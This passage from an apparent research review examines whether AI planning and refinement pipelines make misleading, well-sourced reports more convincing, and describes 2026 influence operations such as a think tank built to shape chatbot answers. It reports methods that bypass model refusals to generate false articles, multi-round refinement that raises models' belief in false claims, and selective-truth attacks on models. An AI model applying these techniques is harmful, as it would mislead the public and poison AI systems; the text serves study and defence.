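Supply is not always plentiful, either. Simon and colleagues allow that new misinformation could spread if there were an unmet demand for it. They mean demand from people who seek out falsehoods, but a data void creates a different kind of unmet demand. People in Aldermere want to know whether free buses cut traffic and can find almost nothing, so they may accept whatever they find. Simon and colleagues also say that they rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media and cannot rule out larger effects elsewhere.

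A chatbot that searches the web can also bring an obscure page to people who would never have visited it. In November 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* described how AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a candidate for the US Senate, lending them the chatbots' apparent authority. If this happens often, a deceiver could reach people without first winning an audience. Because the case involved a video, it is only indirect evidence about reports with citations.

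Finally, some operations do not try to persuade. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian operations now mostly aim to change what people talk about. They introduce an interview with two Clemson University researchers who followed invented stories about the Ukrainian president from social media into Google searches. Such an operation could succeed even if nobody believed the stories, which weakens any argument that an operation fails if it does not persuade. It adds little support to the worry about planning layers, though, because a propagandist who only wants people to discuss a rumour has little use for pages of citations. Goldstein and colleagues observe that the quality of each message probably matters much less when the aim is to distract.

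### Plans help checkers more than deceivers

The hopeful view rests on the fact that a planning layer records how it reaches its conclusions as it works, a record that deceivers have usually avoided leaving. A full statement of this view is hard to find, but the readable code of Universal Deep Research and the numbered quotations of VeriTrace contain most of the argument. A checker can test the many small claims in a text built this way one at a time, whereas an ordinary essay may offer only a general impression and a list of references.

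Fact-checkers can use planning layers too. A plan to open each citation, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim would work on any subject, so fact-checkers could also save by reusing it. If a misleading report costs two dollars to produce, an automated check might cost about the same, far less than paying a fact-checker for a day. But the check would still start only after the report had begun to circulate.

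Seeing the plan helps a checker more with some faults in a report than with others. The table uses the newspaper's report on school start times as an example. The outline step for that report dropped two passages about schools that had kept their old hours.

| Kind of false support | With the report alone | With the plan and stored evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The checker searches for the document and cannot find it. | The checker also sees that the system never fetched it. |
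| Unsupported citation | The checker opens the source and hunts for the relevant passage. | The checker compares the sentence with the stored quotation. |
| Selective evidence | The checker has to research the subject again to learn what is missing. | The checker reads the list of questions and finds the two dropped passages. |

Seeing the plan helps readers little in detecting invented sources, saves them time in finding unsupported citations, and helps most in detecting selective evidence, which is also where a deceiver has the most to hide. The obvious objection to the hopeful view is that a deceiver would publish the report and withhold the plan. Readers would then find that the citations work but couldn't see which questions the research left out.

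Research on simulated campaigns runs into the same difficulty. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) presents a system that simulates entire influence campaigns on an artificial social platform with up to 100,000 agents. The system records who took part, what they were trying to achieve, what they were allowed to do, who saw which message and how the simulation measured changes in belief. But this record exists because a researcher ran the campaign and wanted other people to inspect it. An investigator of a real operation usually has to start from the published messages and work backwards.

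Supporters of the hopeful view have two answers. The first is that deceivers do not always control the record. Commercial deep research products run on a company's computers, and the company may be able to see a user's instructions and searches even if the public cannot. This would not apply to a deceiver who ran a downloadable model on private machines. The second answer is that customs could change. Readers already have reason to distrust an opinion poll that does not give its sample size. If reputable publishers routinely released their plans and evidence, readers might come to distrust work published without them too.

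That second answer requires a lot of effort from readers, who rarely open even one link. It also requires a way to confirm that the published plan actually produced the report, which records of origin could partly provide. The hopeful view currently seems right about honest work, since an editor with the plan can catch mistakes before they reach the public. Its claim about dishonest work is much weaker, because it depends on someone other than the deceiver holding the record.

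### Judging how likely misuse is

The three views are hard to compare because they rest on different kinds of evidence. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a way to sort that evidence. It divides research on whether people are likely to use a particular AI system for a particular harmful purpose into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. Here the system would be one with a planning layer, and the purpose would be to mass-produce misleading reports that look well sourced.

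Plausibility means that the system can produce the harmful result at least once. Researchers usually test this by red-teaming, in which testers act as hostile users and try to get harmful results. They can do this before the system is released. A single success establishes plausibility, but failed attempts do little to rule it out, because a better instruction or an extra tool might have produced a different result. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. The pseudoscience papers in PseudoBench leave little doubt about plausibility for planning layers.

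Performance is about how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the task, and above all whether it does better than the alternatives. Goldstein and Sastry illustrate this with a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to name four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The result drew policy-makers' attention, but the exercise had not tested whether the students could have done as well with an ordinary search engine. Later studies that made such comparisons had less clear results. Similarly, a misleading report from a planning system may look impressive, but it does not show how much planning helped until somebody compares it with what the same model writes without a plan, or with what a hired writer can do.

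Researchers can measure performance with fixed sets of test questions, experiments on people or cost models such as the one in the 2023 forecast. Field experiments come closest to real conditions. In one, Kreps and Kriner sent 7,132 US state legislators letters, some written by people and some by a language model, and the legislators answered the model's letters only slightly less often. Ethics limits such experiments, because no responsible researcher would give a propaganda agency a new system to study how the agency used it.

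Observed use covers who actually uses the system, for what and how often. AI companies can watch for misuse on their own services, journalists and other investigators can expose operations from outside, and incident databases can reveal trends. This stage matters because experts often guess wrong about how people will misuse a technology. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide their activities.

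Observation also has limits. Many covert operations go undetected, and those may differ from the ones that are found. Collecting more cases does not help if they all come from careless operators. People who ignore a tool today may also adopt it when a better version appears.

The framework fits planning layers imperfectly. Goldstein and Sastry mainly discuss people who use AI systems, and say less about systems that act by themselves. A planning layer falls between the two, since a person chooses the goal and the system may then carry out hundreds of steps without further instructions. The framework also covers how likely misuse is, and only indirectly how much harm it does. A tool could be popular with propagandists and still have almost no effect on the public.

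### Where the views part

With plausibility largely granted, the disagreement comes down to four points.

1. **Whether planning adds quality.** This is a question about performance, and the worry about planning layers depends on it more than the other views do. The most useful experiment would give one model the same sources and the same misleading conclusion, with a plan and without, and ask readers and checkers to judge the results. It should include recent models, because a plan that rescued a weak model might add nothing to a strong one. The sceptics could accept a large gain in quality without changing their position.

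2. **Whether deceivers use planning layers.** OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two influence operations that used false journalists and a think tank. These show that some propagandists want to look like experts. To count as evidence about planning layers in particular, a case would also have to reveal how the operators produced their texts. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence of safety, since a well-sourced report is the kind of product that an investigator might overlook.

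3. **How much the reports affect readers.** An experiment can measure what happens to people who have just read a text. The sceptics mostly doubt that people would come across the text or choose to read it, so a strong result in the laboratory would not refute them. The overall effect depends both on how many people a report reaches and on how much it changes the views of each. A report that wins over half of its readers achieves little if it has ten of them, unless those ten are the councillors of Aldermere. Chatbots belong under this point as well, since they can pass on a report's claims to people who never open it.

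4. **Whether defences work.** Goldstein and Sastry point out that tests of an AI system's performance often leave out the defences that it would meet in practice. A planned report might fool a hurried reader and still fail an automated check of its citations. Tests of the hopeful view should also give the checker only what a deceiver would let out, which normally means the finished report. A method that needs the plan and the stored evidence can help an honest newspaper correct its work, but it will not expose a dishonest one that keeps them to itself.

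## Whether planning produces more convincing falsehoods than simple prompting

Three studies from 2026 come closest to testing whether a plan makes misleading text more convincing. They compared structured ways of generating such text with simpler ones, but their results conflict, and none tested a full planning layer. Studies of academic papers written to a formula examine documents more like those such a layer would produce, but most don't compare structured methods with simpler ones.

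In 2023, false documents written from a single instruction could already mislead question-answering systems. In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write one false document for each of about 3,000 questions, then added these documents to the collections that the systems searched. The false passages made up no more than about 0.1% of a collection, yet the share of correct answers fell by 14% to 87%, depending on the system and the kind of document. Pan and colleagues also found that the qualities that mislead a machine differ from those that persuade people, which matters because most of the later experiments use AI models as the audience.

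### Drafting, reviewing and rewriting

The clearest evidence that structure helps comes from *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measured how far invented evidence could raise language models' belief in false claims. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 false claims at three levels of subtlety, starting from real news articles on eight subjects. The same model then played three roles. A planner drafted several pieces of evidence for each claim, a reviewer judged how credible they looked, and a refiner rewrote the weak ones. The review and rewriting could take several rounds.

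Seven model configurations rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without the evidence. After three rounds of refinement, belief was on average 93% higher than with no evidence. Wan and colleagues also measured belief after the first draft and after one round, which shows how much of the gain came at each stage. The table gives three of the models' average ratings of the subtlest claims.

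| Evidence shown with the claim | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 | 2.56 | 2.00 |
| First draft | 1.72 | 2.68 | 1.79 |
| After one round of refinement | 3.57 | 3.69 | 3.15 |
| After three rounds | 3.91 | 3.85 | 3.39 |

The first drafts hardly worked, and they made two of these three models more sceptical. The average rise in belief across all models and levels, calculated from the published scores, was less than 4% after the first drafts and 75% after one round of refinement. The pattern was similar for false claims from 16 existing datasets of real misinformation, where first drafts raised GPT-5's belief by 11% and one round of refinement raised it by 70%.

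This is good evidence for a fixed sequence of drafting, reviewing and rewriting, which a planning layer could easily run, but much weaker evidence for planning itself. Despite its name, the planner made no outline and ran no searches, and the evidence came from short comments rather than reports with citations. Refinement also used more model calls than a first draft, so a fairer comparison would use the same number of calls to write separate drafts and keep the best one.

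The reviewer and the audience were also language models, so refinement may partly have tailored the text to language models' preferences. Human experts rated the finished evidence 3.79 out of 5 for credibility, but Wan and colleagues tested the effect of refinement only with models, so the size of the gain for human readers is unknown.

*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines something closer to selective evidence. Its system divides the work among several roles, which choose and arrange only true statements so that other AI models infer something false. In tests based on real rumours, its success rate reached 74.4% against proprietary models and 70.6% against models with downloadable weights. These rates do not measure how much the division of roles contributed, and the targets were again AI models.

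### When refusals look like quality

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, found an even larger advantage for a structured method, but most of it has little to do with how good the texts were. They studied how much work a false article would make for fact-checkers, who have to decide quickly which articles to check. They divide this "verification complexity" into five parts: how many specific, testable claims the article makes, how much harm it could do, how credible its sources seem, how closely it resembles real journalism, and how much effort a check would take.

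The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with seven ways of requesting misinformation. Each combination covered 60 topics and two tasks, writing a false article from scratch and distorting a real one, making 5,880 attempts in total. GPT-5.2 then scored the articles only on how they looked, without checking any facts. The researchers had first adjusted its instructions to match two people's judgements on a sample of 100.

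The overall score also counts how often a method works:

VEX = *S* × *N* × *D*

Here *S* is the share of attempts that produce a valid article in the required format, *N* is the share the model does not refuse, and *D* is the average of the five ratings. The next table compares a direct request with ISC, a structured method from some of the same researchers' earlier study of failures in models' safeguards. All figures are percentages for the task of writing an article from scratch.

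| Measure | Direct request | ISC |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, testable claims | 77.6 | 95.5 |
| Potential harm | 52.8 | 53.2 |
| Apparent credibility of sources | 51.5 | 81.1 |
| Resemblance to real journalism | 51.1 | 63.3 |
| Effort needed for a check | 54.9 | 55.4 |
| **Average of the five (*D*)** | **57.6** | **69.7** |
| Valid output (*S*) | 42.1 | 99.5 |
| Not refused (*N*) | 31.9 | 99.5 |
| **VEX score** | **7.7** | **69.0** |

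The structured method's VEX score is nine times as high, but its articles rated only about 1.2 times as high on average. The rest of the gap comes from refusals and invalid outputs. The pattern was similar for distorting real articles, where the structured method had a VEX score of 65.4 against 2.4, but an average rating of about 68 against 58. So most of the advantage should disappear with a model that rarely refuses.

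Even the smaller difference in ratings is uncertain, because models refused some of the direct requests, and the articles they did write may have been milder. An AI fact-checking agent found support for 39.7% of the claims in those articles, compared with 12.4% in the articles written with the structured method. The structured articles named real people and institutions more often (41.9% against 26.3%), so they attached more false claims to real names, which is closer to an unsupported citation than to an invented source. They also looked better sourced but did not seem harder to check.

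Huang and colleagues also found that an article cost an average of 1.45 cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check with the AI agent, about 12 times as much. For the cheapest model, checking cost 169 times as much as generating. These figures are less encouraging than the earlier guess that an automated check of a planned report might cost about as much as the report. But they are for short articles, and a planned report like VeriTrace's costs far more to generate.

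### When stepwise planning added little

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of planning with simple prompting, and it found almost no benefit from planning. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, generated 10,794 short narratives about recent events in health, finance, education, elections and public services. They wrote some from a simple ("naive") instruction and some from an instruction with an example. For the rest, they analysed the context and the angle of the story before writing it.

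A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each narrative's credibility from 0 to 1 and judged whether people would be likely to share it. It accepted narratives that scored at least 0.60 and were judged likely to be shared. Stepwise planning raised the average credibility of GPT-4o's narratives slightly, from 0.81 to 0.85, but lowered their acceptance rate from 81% to 73%. The credibility of Llama's narratives barely changed and their acceptance rate fell by two percentage points, while the acceptance rate for Qwen2.5 rose by about three. Kanaan and colleagues judged naive and stepwise texts similarly credible but found the stepwise texts less shareable. They suggest that planning may have made the texts less natural, but they did not test this explanation.

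The comparison is weaker evidence about falsehoods than it seems. Two people checked 150 of the accepted narratives and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. Planning adds little if a model can satisfy the judge by writing something true. Credibility was also high from the start, which left little room for improvement.

The AI judge was also a poor substitute for human readers. There were 46 pairs of narratives in which the judge had accepted only one and two people agreed on which was more trustworthy. They chose the accepted narrative in 29 of those pairs (63%), which could easily be due to chance.

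*Beyond Belief* mainly warns about belief scores like those in *The Facade of Truth*. Kanaan and colleagues gave five models 196 false notices, such as requests for payments or changes to a schedule, along with simulated tools for acting on them. Each model carried out the harmful action for between 27% and 99% of the notices it had just rated untrustworthy. Leaving out the rating raised the rate of harmful actions by an average of 15 percentage points. A text that changes a model's stated belief may therefore have a quite different effect on what the model does.

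### Short posts and long reports

The results probably conflict because the studies tested different kinds of structure. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite a finished draft, which improved the evidence it produced. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan and colleagues had a model think step by step before writing, which did not improve its narratives. Reviewing a draft can correct mistakes that thinking ahead may not prevent. It is less likely that the results conflict because planning helps long reports but not short posts, since the texts in both studies were short.

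The measures also differed. Shareability matters for a social media post, but a town councillor reading a report on free buses does not need to want to share it, so a structured text that scores badly as a post might still do well as a report.

Length could still matter in a way that none of the three studies tested. A short post can make one point without citing anyone. In a separate analysis by Kanaan and colleagues, texts written to mislead often used vague phrases such as "many residents" and "some experts", which were absent from neutral texts by the same models. A long report with citations has to name its sources, keep its figures consistent and avoid contradicting itself. Planning ought to help more with these tasks, and it improved factual support in some of the honest summarising systems described earlier, but whether it would also make a false report more convincing is unknown.

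Existing work on longer deceptive texts does not show whether planning makes falsehoods more convincing than simple prompting does. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) got AI reviewers to accept up to 82.0% of the fabricated research papers in one condition, but all the papers came from the same basic pipeline, so the result cannot show what its structure contributed. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes the use of blueprints to produce misleading documents for testing research agents, but a blueprint's usefulness for that purpose is weak evidence of its effect on human readers.

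### Hundreds of papers from one plan

A program-like plan can produce long, scholarly-looking documents in bulk. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, generated 288 complete finance papers to show how easily somebody could do it. They started with 31,460 signals, built from companies' accounts, that might predict stock returns. Data-quality filters left 17,074, and increasingly strict statistical tests cut these to 96.

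Language models then turned each surviving signal into three papers. GPT-3.5 gave the signals scholarly names, such as "Operating Liquidity Margin" for the ratio of current assets to a standard measure of earnings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the text to a fixed plan, which set aside 300 words of each introduction for the hypothesis and 300 for the contribution to the field. Finding and testing the signals took about a day of computing, and writing the papers took minutes.

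The three papers about each signal reported the same result but gave different economic explanations for it. Each paper presented its explanation as a hypothesis that the data had confirmed, although the model was given the result before it wrote the hypothesis. Researchers call this HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and Novy-Marx and Velikov listed the papers under the pseudonym I. M. Harking. A result that fits three explanations equally well gives no reason to prefer any of them, but a reader who saw only one of the papers would not know that the result also fit two other explanations.

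Some of the papers also cited works that do not exist, but the statistics were sound. The later version in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), reports 95 signals instead of 96. The exercise is strong evidence that a plan can run repeatedly on new subjects. It did not test whether the papers would convince expert readers, or whether a single instruction would have produced papers as good.

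### How real data can support a false finding

A search through thousands of signals can also produce false findings from entirely genuine data. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Suppose that somebody tests whether each of 100 foods affects how well people sleep, and that in reality none of them does. All 100 null hypotheses, which state that a food has no effect, are then true. The expected number of "significant" results is

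100 × 0.05 = 5.

If a writer runs 100 tests at the 5% significance level and no real effects exist, about five tests on average will give a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. If there are five, the writer could turn them into five reports, each with a respected data source and correct figures. A reader of any one report would see a result that chance rarely produces in a single test, without learning about the 95 tests that found nothing.

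False effects are harder to spot when they are mixed with real ones. Suppose the writer tests ten more foods that do affect sleep, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The writer will now find about eight real effects along with the five false ones, so roughly 38% of the reports (5 out of 13) will be wrong.

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence when there are more tests. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than 0.05% of the time, which keeps the risk of even one false finding to 5% or less. The correction works only if the reader knows how many tests there were, and a misleading report can leave that out. Another remedy is to repeat the successful tests on new data. On average, only 0.25 of the five false results would pass again.

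The same arithmetic makes the finance papers look better. If none of the 17,074 signals had predicted returns, about 854 should have passed the first test at the 5% level, but 7,102 did. The comparison is rough because many signals draw on the same accounts, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so many passes.

A finding from a blind search is not necessarily false. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022), Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann searched 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted returns in the past. The successful ratios kept 51% of their predictive power in later years, only slightly less than predictors published in academic journals. In the finance papers, the invented explanations are a more serious problem than the statistics.

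### Formulaic papers in medicine

Medical journals have already published many formulaic papers. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, examined papers based on the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a large US health survey with free public data. The latest round has more than 700 variables, and standard software can download and analyse them, so a writer can pair one variable after another with a disease. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* points out that such a respected source can give a paper instant credibility.

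Suchak and colleagues found 341 papers that each linked a single factor to a health condition. Journals published an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers reporting significant links to factors ranging from vitamin C to dental health. When the researchers corrected those 28 results for multiple testing, only 13 remained significant. The evidence for the other 15 is weaker than each paper suggests, though those results may still be true.

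Many papers also used only part of the survey. Of 14 papers about one measure of inflammation, ten left out some of the available years. Two of them studied the measure's link with diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020. There can be good reasons for leaving out years, but trying several periods and reporting only the best would be another way of running many tests and hiding most of them.

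Redundant papers have also become more common. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identifies 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and condition as at least one other paper. The number of such papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

The timing of the rise fits the spread of AI writing tools, and Suchak and colleagues suspect that paper mills (businesses that sell low-quality or fake manuscripts) may be using them. But the rise does not show which papers involved AI, let alone a planning layer, and people can follow a formula without either. A weak result also does not show an intention to deceive, since a researcher may honestly test one idea without knowing how many others have tested something similar. The papers do show that formulaic work built on real data can get past journal editors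 and reviewers in large numbers.

### The same automation as a check

AI agents can also show how much a finding depends on choices the reader never sees. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used them to retest 324 papers about the effects of events such as new stock-market rules. The agents rebuilt the data, listed the choices behind each analysis, such as which companies to include, and reran it with other defensible choices. A typical paper involved 26 choices, with 215 options in total. A different agent checked each agent's work, and ordinary code checked the files after every step.

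On average, only 25% of the defensible versions kept the direction of the published effect and were significant at the modest 10% level. Among findings the agents had reproduced, the paper's own analysis kept its result in 81% of cases when they applied a common statistical standard. That share fell to 64% with one choice changed and to 47% with three or more changed.

A writer who wanted a particular result could exploit the same freedom by trying many versions and publishing the one that produced it. Gao and Xiao do not allege that this happened in the papers, and stress that a true effect can lose significance in some versions. For 77 of the papers, the agents had to use at least some substitute data, which may also have made the findings look weaker.

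Until recently, such checks took too much work to do in bulk. Gao and Xiao cite human teams that needed an average of 13 working days to reproduce a single article and test its robustness. Their results support the hopeful view of planning layers in one respect, because a checker who has the data can look for missing analyses without seeing the writer's plan. A checker could not do this for a report that relies on private data or on no data.

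### What a decisive experiment would compare

The existing experiments mix up several possible causes. Refinement uses extra model calls, a structured request can prevent refusals, and a plan may help only with long texts. In the experiment suggested earlier, one model argues for a misleading conclusion from the same sources with and without a plan. It would need more than these two versions to separate the causes. The model could write the report in five ways, on a harmless subject such as Aldermere's free buses.

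| Version | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| One instruction, one draft | How convincing the model is without help |
| One instruction, many drafts, with the best one kept | Whether extra model calls alone explain any gain |
| One draft, followed by review and rewriting | What refinement adds without a plan |
| A plan with an outline and stored evidence, but no review | What planning adds by itself |
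| The same plan, followed by review and rewriting | Whether planning and refinement work better together |

All versions except the single draft should use about the same number of model calls. The researchers should count refusals separately, so that a version does not look more persuasive just because the model agreed to write it more often. They should also repeat the comparison at two lengths, perhaps 200 words and 20 pages, with both an older and a recent model.

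People should judge the reports without knowing which version they have. Ordinary readers would say how far they accept the conclusion before and after reading, and the researchers would then tell them the truth. Professional fact-checkers would try to find what is wrong within a time limit. If half of the readers accept the conclusion of the simplest report, the experiment would need about 390 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. It would also need many topics besides the buses, because a plan that works on one topic may not work on another.

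The fact-checkers should also record what share of the reports are good enough to use without further editing. The cost formula for influence operations depends on that share, and no study has measured it for misleading reports written with and without a plan.

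## False research institutes and journalists exposed in 2026

Four operations exposed between August and October 2026 give evidence of what deceivers actually do, which experiments can't. All four relied on looking like research or serious journalism. One filled a website with reports that cited real sources, another copied the work of real scholars, a third hired researchers who did not know whom they were working for, and the fourth offered articles by invented journalists to real editors.

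### The Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like an American think tank that studies the causes of antisemitism. It published 124 reports between 6 and 14 August 2026, according to *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026), an account of a Guardian investigation. The reports contained more than 560,000 words in total, and 73 of them came out in two days. The Guardian found no sign that the institute existed as a legal entity anywhere, and the institute's website gave no address and named no researchers.

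Almost every headline is a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" The reports answer in a neutral tone, with footnotes and tables of contents, and their sources include the World Bank, UN agencies, Amnesty International and the Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics. The sources are real, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, but the reports do not link to them, so readers have to search for each one. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) adds that the institute often cites the Israeli army and foreign ministry, although it describes the research it cites as peer-reviewed and academic.

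Piro Inc., a New York media company, filed the reports with the US Justice Department under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign governments in the United States to disclose it. *Israel’s flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026) traces the contracts from Piro to the German arm of the advertising group Havas, and from there to the Israeli government's advertising agency. The paperwork includes an invoice for $900,000, dated 30 April, and a later one for $100,000.

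Chatbots seem to be a large part of the intended audience. The website has a file that makes it easier for language models to read, and Piro sells a service for shaping what chatbots tell their users. According to Porath, the filings also show that the site's makers used res.ai, a service that teaches companies to write material that chatbots are likely to cite.

Unlike the other three operations, Hanover names its sponsor. Porath writes that the website originally claimed the institute had no outside funding, but that by mid-August a note at the foot of the page named Piro and the Israeli agency. The institute now says its funder does not choose topics, review drafts or approve conclusions, according to AIthropology Lab's *לייצר את המקור כדי לייצר את התשובה* (2026), a commentary in Hebrew. The note helps visitors to the website, but someone who comes across a Hanover figure in a chatbot's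 answer may never see it.

### Real sources and repeated phrases

The Guardian concluded that the reports consistently framed evidence in ways that blunted criticism of Israel. It supported this judgement by counting phrases, and found that 20 of the 124 reports noted that no court had issued a final verdict when human rights organisations accused Israel of genocide or apartheid. 404 Media gave another example, a report on hunger in Gaza which argued that a seventh organisation reaching the same conclusion as the others would add only another assertion.

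Even an accurate caveat of this kind can bias a collection of reports if the reports apply it mainly to one side. The counts are mixed, however. Fifty-five reports warned that the source of casualty or aid figures was "a party to the events", and they applied this wording to both Israeli and Palestinian figures. Responsible Statecraft also found reports that contradicted the Israeli government. One said there was only weak evidence that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents, an explanation the Israeli prime minister has promoted.

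The Hanover reports cited one academic study 454 times. The study, from 2022, examined antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of British, French and German media outlets. The citations appeared in 88 reports, an average of about five per report. A reader who saw several of these reports might mistake the one study for a broad body of evidence. Somebody would have to check each sentence that cited the study to find out whether the study supported it.

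The institute says it omits bylines because a finding "should stand or fall on its sources" and because naming researchers would expose them to harassment. Harassment is plausible on such a heated subject, but judging a finding only by its sources overlooks the possibility that they were chosen selectively.

Daniel Rosenberg, a co-founder of Piro, told Politico that the firm worked to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record and counter misinformation about Israel. Neither Piro nor the institute answered 404 Media's questions. The articles by 404 Media and Responsible Statecraft include no comment from the Israeli government.

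### Whether AI wrote the Hanover reports

Two news organisations tested the reports with AI detectors, which estimate from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it. 404 Media ran three articles through Pangram, which classed everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 randomly chosen articles through GPTZero, which flagged 11 as AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence.

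The twelve articles suggest that GPTZero would probably flag most of the collection, although that would not prove its classifications correct. If it had classified a quarter of the collection as human-written, a random sample of twelve would have contained none of those articles only about 3% of the time (0.75¹²). Pangram's result for the bibliographies is weaker evidence that a person compiled them, because a list of references contains little prose for a detector to analyze.

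No account includes an admission from Piro or a draft that would settle whether AI wrote the text, and Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* says that its reporters could not independently confirm AI authorship. The institute's statement mentions researchers but does not say whether they used AI.

The detector results are better evidence of AI use than the nine-day publication period, because the institute may have prepared the reports well before August. Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) is dated 25 June and marked as updated on 6 August, the day before the Justice Department received a copy. If work began when Havas issued the first invoice, there were about 15 weeks to write 560,000 words. Five writers could have done that at about 7,500 words a week each, which is difficult but possible for researched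 work.

### Borrowed scholars and copied papers

The International Burke Institute describes itself as an "expert community" based in Israel, and its website once claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says the company came across the institute while investigating social media posts from ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. OpenAI's investigators sampled 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that the website had copied 34 of them from elsewhere on the internet.

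Some copies named the wrong author. The website credited an article by three Migration Policy Institute researchers, including Kate Hooper, to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used Howell's photograph. OpenAI suspects that the operators wanted authentic content while obscuring where it came from. The similar names also suggest a careless mix-up. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the website changed the credit to Hooper after the exposure. A mix-up of names would not explain why another article, by Yunas Samad of Bradford University, appeared under the name of a professor at Nottingham.

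The scholars had not agreed to any of this, as far as reporters could establish. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no connection with the institute, although its website listed her as an expert and offered one of her real papers. Two other listed experts had died before the institute existed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that at least three of the council's current and former experts were on the list and had never heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner of the institute.

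Checking citations would reveal little here, because a paper published by Cambridge University Press is real research even when copied. The institute's connection with the paper's writers was false.

Alongside this borrowed work, the institute published its own "sovereignty index", which compares countries. OpenAI judged that the index portrayed Russia favourably, and that the accompanying country reports were usually critical of Western countries and often polemical. One described France under President Macron as an opened safe being sold off in parts. A report on Germany called the country's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light, which suggests the text was machine-translated from a Slavic language.

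The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the website. OpenAI says its models did not write the website's articles or country reports. It cannot rule out that another company's model wrote them, but 34 of 36 articles were copied, so there was little for any model to write in that part of the site.

Meta followed up information from OpenAI and found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting platforms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The usual test for an invented source is to search for the paper, but a fact-checker would find these papers and would also have to check that the author exists.

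The institute rejected the charge that it was not a legitimate think tank and argued that other people's use of its publications did not prove cooperation or common purpose. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

### Researchers who did not know their employer

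A second Russian operation paid for original research. OpenAI named it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented person who supposedly led a Latin American organisation called the Social Research Center. The centre claimed to research the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the centre.

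The employees apparently did their research in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians. Much of what they published seems to have been original work by people, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports for a superior. Those reports discussed wages and hiring and firing decisions, which led OpenAI to conclude that the group controlled the centre rather than merely watching it.

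They also used ChatGPT to produce forgeries, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group circulated a recording of a supposed water company employee who claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence* that the government denied this. In Peru, the operators claimed to have posed as education officials and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted.

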